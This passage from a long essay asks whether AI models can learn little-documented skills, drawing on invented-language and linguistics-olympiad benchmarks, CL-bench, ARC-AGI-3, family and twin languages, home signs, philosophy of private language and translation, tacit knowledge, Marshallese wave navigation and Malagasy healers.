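The paper's abstract gives GPT-5's English score as 98%, but the detailed results list 98% as the score of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Either way, GPT-5 correctly answered nearly all the questions in English and fewer than half in Camlang.

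A learner can pick the right answer by recognising two or three words, so annotators also checked the explanations. Under their strictest standard, an explanation had to include a correct and complete analysis of the question's grammar, its meaning and all the answer options. The student met this standard on 55.3% of the questions and GPT-5 on none. The zero understates GPT-5's performance, because in 20 of its 22 correct answers it interpreted the options correctly but did not write out the interpretation in full. Under a more lenient standard, which allowed omissions but no errors about meaning, the student scored 68.1% and GPT-5 scored 29.8%.

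The gap is large, but it is based on 47 questions and one student, who presumably had a talent for grammar. The student also spent about eleven minutes on each question, while GPT-5 spent less than two. Liu and colleagues call their results preliminary.

Inventing a language this way takes a lot of work, and there is no community of speakers to consult if the grammar book leaves something open. Liu and colleagues withheld the full grammar and dictionary to keep them out of training data, which also makes it difficult for anyone else to test a model from late 2026.

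### Problems that are still confidential

The International Linguistics Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. A typical problem gives sentences in a little-known language with their translations, and contestants have to work out the rules, explain them and translate new sentences. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 olympiad while these were still secret. Members of the olympiad's jury and problem committee uploaded the problems themselves, and neither the teams entering models nor the other organisers saw them.

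The jury marked five sets of AI answers by the same criteria as the students' answers, without knowing which system had written which. Some of the scores, out of 100, were:

| System | Jury's score | Equivalent result among the students |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | Gold medal (70 or more), fourth of 255 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | Silver medal (58.4 or more) |
| Best answers from four mid-sized open models | 20.3 | Below an honourable mention (35.3) |
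| Winning entry limited to one graphics chip and 30 minutes | 5.9 | Bottom 5% |

This human baseline is much stronger than Camlang's. The contestants came from 46 countries, mostly through national olympiads, and many had practised on past problems. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than all but three of the contestants.

Although the problems were new, all five languages have short Wikipedia articles, and public collections of web pages contain small amounts of text labelled as two of them, Central Alaskan Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye. When Sánchez and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to pick out real words of these languages from four options, it was right 52.5% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 75% of the time, though it did worse on the olympiad problems.

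They also removed the languages' names and background information from the problems. Claude's score on an automatic measure fell by about 3 points, but the margin of error ranged from a loss of 15 to a gain of 10. Averaged over seven models, only the score for Yélî Dnye fell clearly, by 5.8 points. Prior knowledge therefore probably explains little of the medal-level result, although a model could still have recognised a language from its words.

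The main drawback of confidential problems is that they can be used only once, because they become public when the contest takes place. A tester who wants to compare next year's models with this year's needs new problems of the same difficulty.

### What the jury noticed

The olympiad awards separate points for explaining the rules, so the jury could compare how models and students had reached their answers. The students tended to find one compact analysis that covered all the data in a problem, while the models more often worked from one question to the next and sometimes contradicted themselves. In the Yélî Dnye problem, for example, Gemini wrote that the language formed nouns for objects by doubling colour words. When asked directly in a later question how the colour words were formed, it switched to the standard account, in which some come from doubling and others from comparisons. The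 testers had asked for a separate explanation of each answer, which may have encouraged such contradictions.

The models were also wordier than the students. They described how they had reached a conclusion, which the olympiad tells contestants not to do, or gave an example sentence instead of the rule the jury wanted. Claude and Gemini used technical terms such as "iambic feet", but not always consistently. Some of the models' rules were needlessly complicated, and even the best models missed general patterns that some students found. In the problem on Komnzo, a language of Papua New Guinea, none of them identified the "-a-" that appears in sentences about the more distant past. The weaker systems invented words and sounds that weren't in the data, and wrote "typically" where a rule had no exceptions.

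Models often described a language's features in the same order as students did, and the parts of a problem that were hard for students tended to be hard for models too, with a correlation of 0.57.

These differences matter for learnability because someone who has learned a language should be able to handle new sentences. A learner with a single consistent analysis can do that, but one that finds a new explanation for each question may get the same test score and then fail on the next sentence. Still, a score of 79.5 that includes points for explanations is hard to get without identifying many of the rules.

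### Why the results differ

Nobody has given the same model all four tests, so we can't say exactly how much each difference between them matters. Several are likely to be important:

| Test | What the learner gets | What it has to produce | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphered languages | Dictionary entries, examples and notes | Whole paragraphs | GPT-5.1: unusable |
| Generated grammars | Every rule and word | An exact translation | GPT-5: near-perfect on small grammars, much worse on large ones |
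| Camlang | A grammar book and a dictionary | One of six letters | GPT-5 and o3: 46.8% |
| Olympiad problems | A small set of examples | Short answers and explanations | Claude Opus 4.8: 79.5 points |

The olympiad result comes from a newer generation of models. Earlier studies found that even the best models did poorly on such puzzles, so a newer model might also do much better on Camlang. But release date doesn't fully explain the scores, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 52.2 on the olympiad's automatic measure, compared with 75.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

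An olympiad problem is also much smaller than a language. It contains enough data to solve it and little else, while a Camlang learner has to find the relevant entries and rules in two books. The experiments with generated grammars suggest that size alone can be a serious obstacle.

The best result here came from the olympiad, where the solver had to infer the rules, while GPT-5 had trouble with Camlang even though it was given the rules. This is surprising if applying rules is easier than working them out, but the age of the models and the amount of material probably mattered more than whether the rules were supplied.

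Longer answers leave more room for error, and writing a new language is harder than understanding it. GPT-5.1 did especially badly at writing paragraphs in a disguised language. At the olympiad, the leading models averaged about 28.5% on the automatic measure when translating from English into Komnzo, even though several did well translating Komnzo into English. But answer length can't explain the low scores on Camlang, where the model only had to choose a letter.

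The scoring differs as well. The jury gave credit for each rule a solver identified, whereas in the cipher experiment one critical error made a whole paragraph count as worthless. Percentages from these tests therefore can't be compared directly.

### Rule systems other than languages

Researchers can use the same methods to test other skills. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, created CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks based on 500 collections of written material. To make the material new, experts invented it, altered real facts or chose very recent or specialised information. A model might have to judge a case under the laws of a fictional country, or follow the manual for a drone-delivery system that doesn't exist.

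Ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. *ContextGuard* (2026) notes that GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks without the material, so it is very unlikely to have known the answers already.

The scores look low partly because a model must satisfy every requirement of a task to pass, and tasks have 16.6 requirements on average. If a model met each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about 17% of such tasks. Real requirements aren't independent, but a model could still score 17.2% after learning most of the material. In one case, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery and wanted to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use a command that wasn't in the manual, but it failed the task because its alternative plan left out the compulsory airspace request.

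The requirements seem mostly fair. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it checked to the task or the supplied material. But Dou and colleagues didn't test any people, so nobody knows how many of the tasks a careful human reader would solve.

On average, the models did about 6 percentage points worse on tasks that required them to discover patterns or work in simulated environments than on tasks with explicit rules. Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring rules is harder than applying them, but the first category includes different kinds of tasks. GPT-5.1 solved only 16.8% of those based on observations but 31.1% of those based on experimental data, which is better than its overall score, so it didn't always do worse when it had to find the rule itself.

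There is little evidence of how the newest models would do on CL-bench. In October 2026, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) still listed 28.1% as the best reported result, from a method that had GPT-5.1 list requirements and check its answer against them. A related test, described in *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), measures how well models follow a long set of supplied instructions, again with strict marking. Its best score rose from 21.9% in June 2026 to 36.2% with Claude Fable 5, which came out soon afterwards.

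Progress was much faster on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal by trying actions and seeing what changes. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

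A conclusion drawn in March that language models couldn't learn unfamiliar rules by exploring was out of date within eight months. The models may have improved because they became better at learning in general, or because their developers trained them on similar games once they knew what the test was like. In the second case, a game the models had never seen could still be of a familiar type. Scores on the standard setup are better evidence than the 100% score of whether a model can learn any human skill, because a general learner shouldn't need people to adapt its setup for each new kind of task.

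### From a sample to skills nobody has written down

No one can test every skill, so a claim about all skills has to rest on a sample, and a sample supports conclusions only about the class it came from. With generated grammars, the tester knows exactly what that class is and can draw as many examples from it as she likes. Good results on enough of them would support a firm conclusion, but only about grammars of that kind.

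The other samples are closer to real human skills, but their creators chose them to be learnable from written material. The olympiad's committee makes sure contestants can solve each problem using only what is on the page. Camlang's designers revised their grammar over three rounds, using the differences between four students' translations to find gaps in the rules. Someone learning a real language or craft may need something nobody has recorded.

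All the language tests and CL-bench also depend on someone having written down at least part of the skill. They prevent the model from relying on what it already knew, but they supply the rules, word lists or examples that the unnamed village in Smith-Ruiu's essay lacks. A model that did well on all of them could probably learn much of the village's speech from a linguist's notes. We'd know much less about whether it could learn without the notes, when it would have to decide what to ask and notice when a speaker was joking.

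ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to that situation, because the player has to gather its own evidence. But a game responds to every move for as long as the test allows, while a villager may be busy or may not want to explain.

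## Speech shared by one household

Few families write down the words that only they use, so a learner usually has to get evidence of them from the family. Linguists call this vocabulary a familect or familylect. According to Overland's *Give the Bruce your swizzle stick*, Bent Søndergaard used the term "familylect" in 1991 for talk within multilingual families, and others have since used it more widely.

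The linguist Cynthia Gordon began studying familects about 25 years ago, when four families in the Washington area carried audio recorders for a week. She also visited the families, and at one lunch table Natalie, a girl of almost three, watched her eating grapes and told her twice, "you just pop them in". Gordon took this as a remark about grapes. Later, as she explains in Reach Out and Read's *Familylect* (2026), she played a recording from before her visit and found that Natalie had been quoting her mother, who had said it when she tried to persuade Natalie to eat grapes without having them peeled. The words were ordinary English, but Gordon missed part of their meaning because she hadn't heard the earlier conversation.

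In *Every family has a secret language. Experts call it 'familect'*, Gibson (2025) collected words that vary widely in how easily a newcomer could guess them. The easier ones include "shaker cheese" for grated parmesan and "glormy" for gloomy and stormy weather. But nobody could guess what one family means by "Steves", their word for frozen waterfalls since a teenage son shouted the name on a car journey in 2010. Gibson's daughter, at about two, called grapes "beaks". The family never found out why, but they understood her and adopted the word. Even with a week of recordings, Gordon sometimes had to ask a family what a word meant.

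A relative occasionally writes a glossary. The American Scholar's *Family Language* describes a glossary of "Glynnese" published in 1851 by Lord Lyttelton, who had married into the Glynne family. In it, "hydra" means rubbish worth keeping and "groutle" means rubbish to throw away. A language model with that glossary in its prompt would have little more to learn about either word.

### Twins who understand only each other

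Some twins speak in a way their parents can't follow. *Autonomous Languages of Twins* (Bakker, 1987) compared nine such languages from families who spoke Danish, English, Estonian or another European language. Bakker rejected the name "secret language" because nearly all the children spoke nothing else, and some got upset when their parents didn't understand them. He also denied that twins invent these languages. In all nine, at least 90% of the words came from the parents' language or imitated sounds.

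For example, Danish twins said "bap ep dop" for "Mandse har slaaet hesten itu", meaning that Mandse had broken the hobby horse. The twins had turned the m of "Mandse" into b, replaced the consonants in the middle of "Mandse" and "hesten" with p, and dropped the unstressed syllables. Bakker couldn't trace "dop". These languages differed from the parents' speech more in grammar than in vocabulary. The children used no word endings or prepositions and tended to put the most important word first. Bakker thinks such languages develop when two children learn to speak at the same time, spend much of the day alone together and reinforce each other's mistakes.

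Estimates of how common twin language is depend on the definition. Hayashi, Hayakawa and colleagues (2006) found in *Relationship Between Parents' Report Rate of Twin Language and Factors Related to Linguistic Development* that mothers reported it for 48.6% of 580 Japanese twin pairs aged two to four. It typically began at about age two and lasted ten months. In *Prevalence and developmental course of 'secret language'*, Thorpe and colleagues (2001) distinguished speech that twins use with everyone but their parents can't understand from speech that twins use only with each other. According to Science Update, the psychiatrist Michael Rutter found that only 6% of the twins he studied had a separate language that they alone understood.

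Knowing Danish and how small children simplify sounds helps an outsider interpret "bap ep dop", but the outsider still needs to know what the twins were talking about. By contrast, Smith-Ruiu's twins can already say "cow", but they say "bow" to get a reaction.

### Gestures that deaf children invent

Deaf children whose hearing families don't sign can't adapt their parents' words. Many invent gestures instead, which researchers call home signs. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues found that home signs are more systematic than the gestures the children see their mothers make. In *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology* (2025), Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow extend this claim to handshapes, which are roughly the counterpart of sounds in a spoken language.

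In *Successful communication does not drive language development*, Carrigan and Coppola (2017) tested how well other people understand home signs. Four deaf adults in Nicaragua, each with a separate system, described short films of simple events, such as a man kissing a woman or a sheet of paper burning. Each signer's mother watched the descriptions and chose the matching picture from four. The mothers were correct between 46% and 75% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did better when a hearing son or daughter described the same events in Spanish.

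Carrigan and Coppola then gave the task to four deaf users of American Sign Language who had never seen these home signs. Each scored higher than the mother who had watched the same descriptions, and three of the four differences were statistically significant. Relatives who had first seen the signs as young children did better than those who had first seen them as adults, but the number of years they had spent with the signer made no clear difference.

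The test shows that a stranger with the right background can understand the gestures themselves better than someone who has seen them for decades. The strangers had used a visual language since early childhood. The test doesn't show that they would understand more than the mothers in daily life, because it removed the context and shared history that the mothers rely on at home. The researchers had another advantage, since they had chosen the films and knew what each description was about.

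### Private in fact and private in principle

A "private language" in philosophy is much stranger than household speech. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a language whose words refer to the speaker's immediate sensations, which only the speaker can know, so nobody else could understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* contrasts this with a personal code, which someone else could in principle decipher, however obscure.

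In Wittgenstein's best-known example, a man keeps a diary of a certain sensation. He writes "S" when he has it and intends to do the same whenever it returns. He can't define the sign in other words, so he can only concentrate on the feeling as he writes. Concentrating on it gives "S" a meaning only if it establishes what would count as using the sign correctly later.

Suppose he writes "S" again the next day. If he means "the sort of feeling I'm having now", the entry can't be wrong, because the feeling it describes also supplies its meaning. Wittgenstein says that "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct", which means that we can't talk about correctness here. If he means "the feeling I called S yesterday", he is assuming that yesterday's sign had a meaning, which is what he needed to establish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument is about whether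 there was ever a meaning to remember, and it is a mistake to read it, as many have, as an argument about the unreliability of memory.

Every reading of these passages is controversial. Hymers (2025), in *Wittgenstein on Private Language, Sensation and Perception*, denies that Wittgenstein was trying to refute the possibility of a private language or to show that language is intrinsically social. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, thinks the diary argument fails, partly because of languages that merely happen to be private. Like the diarist, a man who never shows anyone his ordinary code has nobody to correct him, yet his code seems to mean something.

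At least two people understand household speech, so we can judge it without settling this dispute. If one twin calls a horse a "bow", the other can object. The lovers who say "cleepy" learned the word from each other's voices and behaviour, without feeling each other's sensations. A third person with the same evidence could in principle learn the word too.

### Would watching settle the meanings?

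The philosopher W. V. O. Quine asked what a linguist could learn about an unknown language from behaviour alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his example, in which a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests this by asking "Gavagai?" when other rabbits appear. The speaker agrees each time, but disagrees when she asks about an owl.

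However, "undetached rabbit part" would fit all his answers equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But a "yes" helps only if she has translated "is the same as" correctly, and the phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Quine concluded that no fact makes one translation the correct one. He still thought people could translate perfectly well, because they have good practical reasons to choose "rabbit".

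Critics object that on Quine's view speakers wouldn't know what their own words mean. His student Donald Davidson agreed that behaviour leaves several interpretations open, but thought this was harmless. Temperature is just as real whether we measure it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. An interpreter has to keep to one scheme. She also has to assume that the speaker is rational and has mostly intelligible beliefs, an assumption known as the principle of charity. Lepore and Ludwig report that Davidson even denied that knowing a shared language is necessary or sufficient for communication. A guest who hears "shaker cheese" for the first time and passes the parmesan has understood the request without already knowing the family's term.

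Davidson also held that an interpreter can sometimes choose whether to attribute an unusual meaning or a false belief to a speaker. When Gibson's daughter asked for "beaks", she may have meant grapes by the word, or she may have meant beaks and believed that grapes were beaks. Her parents could give her the grapes without deciding which was true.

There may therefore be no way to determine a single correct translation of "bow" from behaviour. But the same is true of "cow", and the problem affects human linguists as much as machines. A learner that takes "bow" to mean "undetached cow part" will still use it on all the right occasions and pass any reasonable test.

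Further observation can settle the doubts that would affect its score, such as whether "bow" includes bulls and toy cows, and whether the twins say it when their mother isn't there. If they lose interest as soon as she stops reacting, the word is at least partly a way of teasing her. A learner that had recorded only the cows would miss this because it hadn't seen her face.

### Fifty words and 214 bits

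Suppose a household has 50 arbitrary words like "Steve". The learner knows the 50 things they stand for, but not which word goes with which thing. There are 50 possibilities for the first word, 49 for the next and so on, which makes 50!, or about 3 × 10^64, possible matchings. If they are all equally likely, finding the right one takes

> log2(50!) ≈ 214 bits

A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, so a learner needs at least 215 such answers to guarantee success. Seeing someone use a word for an object gives more, about 5.6 bits (log2(50)) for the first word and slightly less for each later one. After 49 words, the learner can work out the last by elimination.

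With no evidence, the learner has a one-in-50 chance of being right about each word. More intelligence wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't with the two villages' words for a cow. A new daughter-in-law would be in the same position until somebody told her.

A regular game takes much less evidence to learn. Suppose the twins replace the first consonant of every animal's name with b. After hearing only "bow" for cow, a learner can't tell whether there is a rule. After "bicken" for chicken and "beep" for sheep, it can guess the rule and predict "boat" for goat. English has about 24 consonant sounds, so a learner that already knows the kind of game needs only log2(24), or about 4.6 bits, to identify the new consonant. Even if it had to consider 1,000 kinds of game with 24 versions each, it would need less than 15 bits. The twins can still break their rule, and the learner will need new evidence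 for each exception.

The languages Bakker studied are in between, because the children's distortions followed patterns but weren't fully predictable. If knowing Danish narrowed each of 50 distorted words to two possible meanings, at most 50 bits would remain to be learned.

### What saying "cleepy" does

Smith-Ruiu thinks that treating household words as names for things, as we have so far, leaves out most of what matters. In The Hinternet he calls the affectionate part of "cleepy" a metacommunicative signal, a term he takes from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. Such a signal shapes the relationship between the people talking, without stating anything. He suspects that most language works this way, and he argues that a machine can know a language only as a means of transferring information.

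He is right that "cleepy" does more than report tiredness, but it doesn't follow that a machine could learn only the report. A learner can also find out what an utterance does for the people involved. One couple in Gordon's study regularly exchanged endearments in pairs, such as "my love" and "my dove", and used the same pairs while apologising after an argument. Gordon was an outsider, but she could tell from the recording that the words were helping them make up. A system with enough recordings might learn to predict from a missing "my dove" that someone is still angry.

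But if Gordon had called the husband "my dove" herself, she wouldn't have been apologising for the argument, however well she timed it. Knowing a household's speech can involve three different things:

- **Describing it:** saying what the words refer to, when people use them and what they achieve by using them.
- **Using it correctly:** understanding the words and choosing the right one at the right moment.
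- **Taking part:** being someone to whom the family addresses these words, and whose own use of them counts as teasing, affection or an apology.

Describing a household's speech and using it are different skills, and a person can have one without the other. Natalie used her mother's sentence about grapes well at an age when she could hardly have explained it. A linguist might be able to explain it but never think to say it at the right moment.

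It is hard to test whether an outsider can use the speech correctly, because one rule of "cleepy" is that only the two lovers say it. An outsider who knows the rule won't say the word to either of them, so testers would have to check indirectly, perhaps by asking which of several messages one lover would send the other on a particular night.

Taking part in a household's speech isn't a skill, although patience and a good memory may help someone to be accepted. Parents talk to a newborn in the family's own words before it has learned any of them. The home-sign experiment separates taking part from skill in adults too. One mother understood only 46% of her son's descriptions, less than the stranger who watched the same recordings, but she was part of his family and communicated with him every day.

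A human outsider can join in a family's speech by marrying into it, being adopted or becoming a close friend. In each case the family has to accept the newcomer, and no amount of evidence or practice guarantees that they will. Nobody else can become the person to whom one of these lovers has been saying "cleepy" for years. A new partner who found the word in an old letter might pronounce it perfectly and still cause only pain by using it.

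The learnability definition covers skills that a human could learn, so a machine doesn't fail it just because it isn't one of the lovers. A defender of the definition can fairly exclude taking part from those skills, but that doesn't answer Smith-Ruiu's point about what the word is for.

### Can recorded speech stay private?

In Smith-Ruiu's scenario, universal recording and brain implants make an AI the "constant third-party" to people's private games. This gives the AI far more evidence than any human gets. The lovers learned to use "cleepy" without implants, so another learner shouldn't need them either.

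Recording everything is also an inefficient way to learn some words. A recorder installed today would have missed the journey that produced "Steve", and the family might never mention that journey again. A newcomer would ask what the word meant. A fairer test would let the learner listen for a few weeks with the family's permission, ask questions and be corrected.

Whether the speech would stay private depends on what its speakers want from privacy. Some words work only if outsiders don't understand them. Gordon mentions a family who would murmur "FHB", for "family hold back", when there might not be enough food for their guests. The family can't use the code discreetly in front of a guest who knows it. Endearments don't depend on secrecy in the same way, and the couple's were still their own after Gordon heard them.

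She also says the families got used to being recorded. But they had agreed to take part, and the recording lasted only a week, so their experience is weak evidence about permanent surveillance. Two people who knew a machine was always listening might stop saying "cleepy", and the listening would then have removed the evidence the learner needed.

How the model learns the words also matters. If it learns in context, the family could keep the recordings and notes on their own computer, supply them when needed and delete them later. If a company uses the recordings for further training, the words may affect the weights of a model used by millions of people and could turn up in a stranger's conversation. Even the first arrangement adds a listener that can follow the words, as a new son-in-law could, and five-year-old twins are too young to decide whether they want one.

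## Practical knowledge held by a few people

The healer in The Hinternet lets nobody watch him, but anthropologists in Madagascar have met healers who let people watch. Legrip-Randriambelo and Regnier (2014), in *The Place of Healers-Diviners (Ombiasa) in Betsileo Medical Pluralism*, describe the healers of the Betsileo, who live in the island's southern highlands. A session usually starts with divination, using mirrors, seeds or playing cards on which the healer has written signs. The healer then gives a massage, fumigates the patient or prepares a remedy from ingredients such as grated wood, white clay and chicken claws. The healer mixes the remedy in front of the patient, often while talking to ancestors.

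Most Betsileo healers never take lessons. Typically, someone recovers from a severe illness and comes to feel that they have a gift, often one that a relative had before them. When Pierre's father, a healer, died, the family moved his collection of remedies from house to house. Pierre's sister tried to treat people with them but couldn't, and the family eventually decided that Pierre could. He had also spent his childhood watching his father work. Rakoto, who had no healer among his close relatives, asked a respected healer to teach him, and went through an apprenticeship and several initiation rituals.

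Among the Antanosy of southeastern Madagascar, healers normally learn through apprenticeship. Those interviewed by Lyon and Hardesty (2005) had each spent one to five years with an older healer from outside their community. An apprentice first learns to identify plants, find them, process them and decide what to use them for, then moves on to more complex remedies. Apprentices also learn to consult ancestors in a trance, during which the healer moves small black and white seeds into a pattern and reads it afterwards. Healers also have to recognise what they can't treat. One sent a girl to a clinic because he thought she had a kidney infection that needed antibiotics, and she recovered there.

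The complete secrecy Smith-Ruiu describes is therefore an extreme case, but real healers do set limits. One Antanosy healer declined to be interviewed in case it angered her ancestors, and the others rarely allowed photographs.

### Finding islands by the feel of the waves

The Marshall Islands are two chains of low atolls and islands in the Pacific. Sailors can't see even the tops of the palm trees from more than about 20 km away, but traditional navigators detect land from farther off by the way it disturbs the ocean swell. For *Wave Navigation in the Marshall Islands*, Genz et al. (2009) studied how they do it by sailing with Korent Joel, a retired ship's captain, and measuring the waves with a floating buoy.

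The main swell comes from the east with the trade winds. According to the navigators, part of it bounces back from an island, and where the returning waves meet the incoming ones, they tip a boat into a short surfing motion towards land. The rest bends around both sides of the island and crosses behind it, where it rocks a boat from side to side. Navigators can feel these signs up to 40 km from land.

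Southeast of Arno atoll, the whole crew felt the surfing motion, and Captain Korent followed it until they saw palm trees. West of another atoll, everyone felt the rocking, but only he felt a slight pitching caused by a weaker swell. The others couldn't feel the *dilep* either, a line of waves that navigators say connects one island with the next. The buoy didn't detect the reflected waves or the crossing swells that supposedly form the *dilep*. Genz et al. suggest that an expert may feel signals too weak for the buoy to measure, but they also suggest that the *dilep* may be a way of thinking about the sea rather than a physical pattern.

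The skill also involves reasoning. During a 220 km voyage between two atolls, a storm from the west masked the usual swell. Captain Korent worked out that the signs around the destination would be reversed, with the zone of crossing waves to its east. He felt those waves about 30 km from land.

*Navigating the Revival of Voyaging in the Marshall Islands* (Genz 2011) describes how navigators used to train on Rongelap atoll. Students began on land with "stick charts", lattices of roots or palm ribs that show how islands bend the swell. Then they floated in a small canoe at points around a coral reef that disturbs the waves much as an atoll does. Finally, each student sailed for several days to an atoll chosen in advance. The chief gave the title of navigator to any student who found the atoll, and a student who got lost could never become a navigator.

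In 1954 an American nuclear test covered Rongelap in fallout and ended the navigation training there. Captain Korent had learned some navigation from his grandfather, secretly and without the chief's permission, but hadn't finished. He spent four decades captaining government ships and later resumed his studies with older relatives. In 2006 he guided a yacht between two distant atolls by the traditional method, and the chief gave him the title of navigator.

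By then the project had recorded the navigators' wave concepts in writing and pictures. Genz says these records are "of minimal help" in training new navigators, because students have to learn the movements on the water.

### Knowing how and being able to say how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described this difference in general terms in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), as one between knowing *how* and knowing *that*. A student may know that swells bend around islands and still be unable to find an island. Ryle rejected the idea that acting intelligently always means consulting a rule first. People can apply a rule well or badly, so on that view applying it well would require consulting another rule, and so on without end. At some point a person must be able to act intelligently without consulting a rule.

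The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that we can recognise a face without being able to explain how.

Neither argument shows that a machine can't acquire such knowledge. They are a problem for the older approach to AI, in which programmers wrote down an expert's rules. A neural network learns from examples instead, and computers now recognise faces although nobody ever managed to write down how people do it. The network needs suitable examples, and a written description of the skill may not contain any.

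### Copying a laser

Scientists have the same trouble with written descriptions. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Harry Collins was looking for a topic for his master's thesis in sociology in 1970 when he came across a research group trying to copy a new type of laser, the TEA laser, which passes an electric discharge across carbon dioxide gas at atmospheric pressure. Collins then interviewed scientists at other laboratories that were trying to build one, asked where they had got their information, and traced how it had travelled between laboratories.

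Collins published the study as *The TEA Set* (1974). He found that no scientist had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one, and talking to a go-between who hadn't was not enough. Collins had never heard of tacit knowledge when he wrote the paper, but one of the journal's referees told him he was describing it.

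One missing detail was that a certain electrical lead had to be short. Some people with working lasers had short leads without realising that the length mattered, so they had no reason to mention it. A visitor who copied their layout would make the lead short enough by accident.

The study covered a small number of laboratories and didn't test whether better instructions would have worked. Some scientists held back details from their competitors, so not everything missing from the written sources was hard to put into words. Once somebody had noticed that the lead's length mattered, they could tell others in one sentence.

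In a later case, Russian scientists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy, and nobody in the West managed to repeat the measurements until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge. If trained physicists can't reproduce a result from the written record, a machine's failure to do so doesn't show that it learns less well than people.

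### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins argued that the word "tacit" covers three kinds of knowledge. One is relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but haven't, because they are keeping it secret or don't realise the learner needs it. The length of the lead is an example. A machine can acquire this knowledge as soon as somebody writes it down or answers the right question.

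Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. Physicists can write down the rules for balancing on a bicycle, but no rider can follow them fast enough. Collins points out that we might manage it on a small asteroid, where falling over would take minutes. He attributes our failure on Earth to the limits of human bodies and brains, and sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do what they do. Engineers have built robots that ride bicycles.

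Much of wave navigation seems to rely on bodily sensation. Engineers could fit a canoe with motion sensors and train a network to predict the direction of the nearest island from the boat's movements. They know where the islands are, so they could check the predictions without a navigator on board. The buoy failed to detect some of the signs, so this might not work, but the tests were short, and a drifting buoy doesn't move like a canoe under sail.

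Collective tacit knowledge depends on living in a society. For example, a cyclist in traffic has to judge whether a driver will give way, and the customs for this differ between cities and change over time. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society itself, with people's brains connected somewhat like the neurons in one brain. Individuals draw on it by taking part in society. Collins thinks machines can't acquire it because nobody knows how to make a machine a member of a society.

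Fieldworkers often encounter such customs. When Genz visited one atoll with his Marshallese colleague Alson Kelen, people kept asking them about the weather. The two men thought the islanders were testing their knowledge of forecasting. Genz later decided that the islanders probably wanted to know how much navigation the two had learned, and that weather was a more polite subject. Lyon and Hardesty wanted to ask healers about curses until one explained that merely discussing curses implied an ability to inflict them.

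The second example also shows that people can sometimes put a social rule into words for an outsider. The philosopher Stephen Turner goes further and doubts that collective knowledge exists at all. He thinks each person forms their own habits in response to how others react, and that these habits are just similar enough for people to get along. If Turner is right, a machine that got enough of the same reactions might form suitable habits too.

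In *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, Pinch (2013) sees a tension in Collins's work. Collins treats tacit knowledge as something real that a person has or lacks. But in his studies of disputed experiments, scientists couldn't tell whether an experimenter had the necessary skill without first agreeing on what the correct result was.

This difficulty affects some skills more than others. It is easy to tell whether a TEA laser works or a navigator has found the atoll. A healer's success is harder to judge, because many patients would recover anyway and healers differ in how they treat the same illness. To say that a machine had learned to heal, we'd have to decide whether to judge it by its patients' recovery or by the approval of other healers, and the two tests might give different results.

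Collins's examples show that a learner needs continuing contact with people, since customs change and nobody writes all of them down. A model trained on old text with no further contact would gradually fall behind. But the examples don't show that only a human could benefit from that contact.

### Plant medicine known in one language

Some knowledge is rare because few people speak the language in which they pass it on. Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte tried to measure how much medicinal knowledge this applies to, in a study summarised in UZH News' *Language extinction triggers loss of unique medicinal knowledge* (2021). They collected records of 12,495 medicinal uses of 3,597 plant species in 236 Indigenous languages of North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea. More than 75% of the uses were unique, meaning that the records linked them to only one language.

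They then looked up each language in Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages, and each plant in the IUCN Red List of threatened species. In North America and Amazonia, over 86% of the unique knowledge belonged to threatened languages, compared with 31% in New Guinea. Fewer than 5% of the medicinal plants were threatened, so in most cases the plant is likely to outlast the language of the people who use it.

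These percentages depend heavily on which cultures researchers have studied. Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte (2026), in *The forest of knowledge under global change*, collected 90,536 reports of all kinds of plant use in the Amazon basin from 700 works published between 1504 and 2023. They linked 74% of the uses to only one culture each. But five cultures account for 47% of the reports, and about half of the region's Indigenous groups don't appear in the literature, so a use that looks unique may be common among neighbouring groups that botanists haven't asked.

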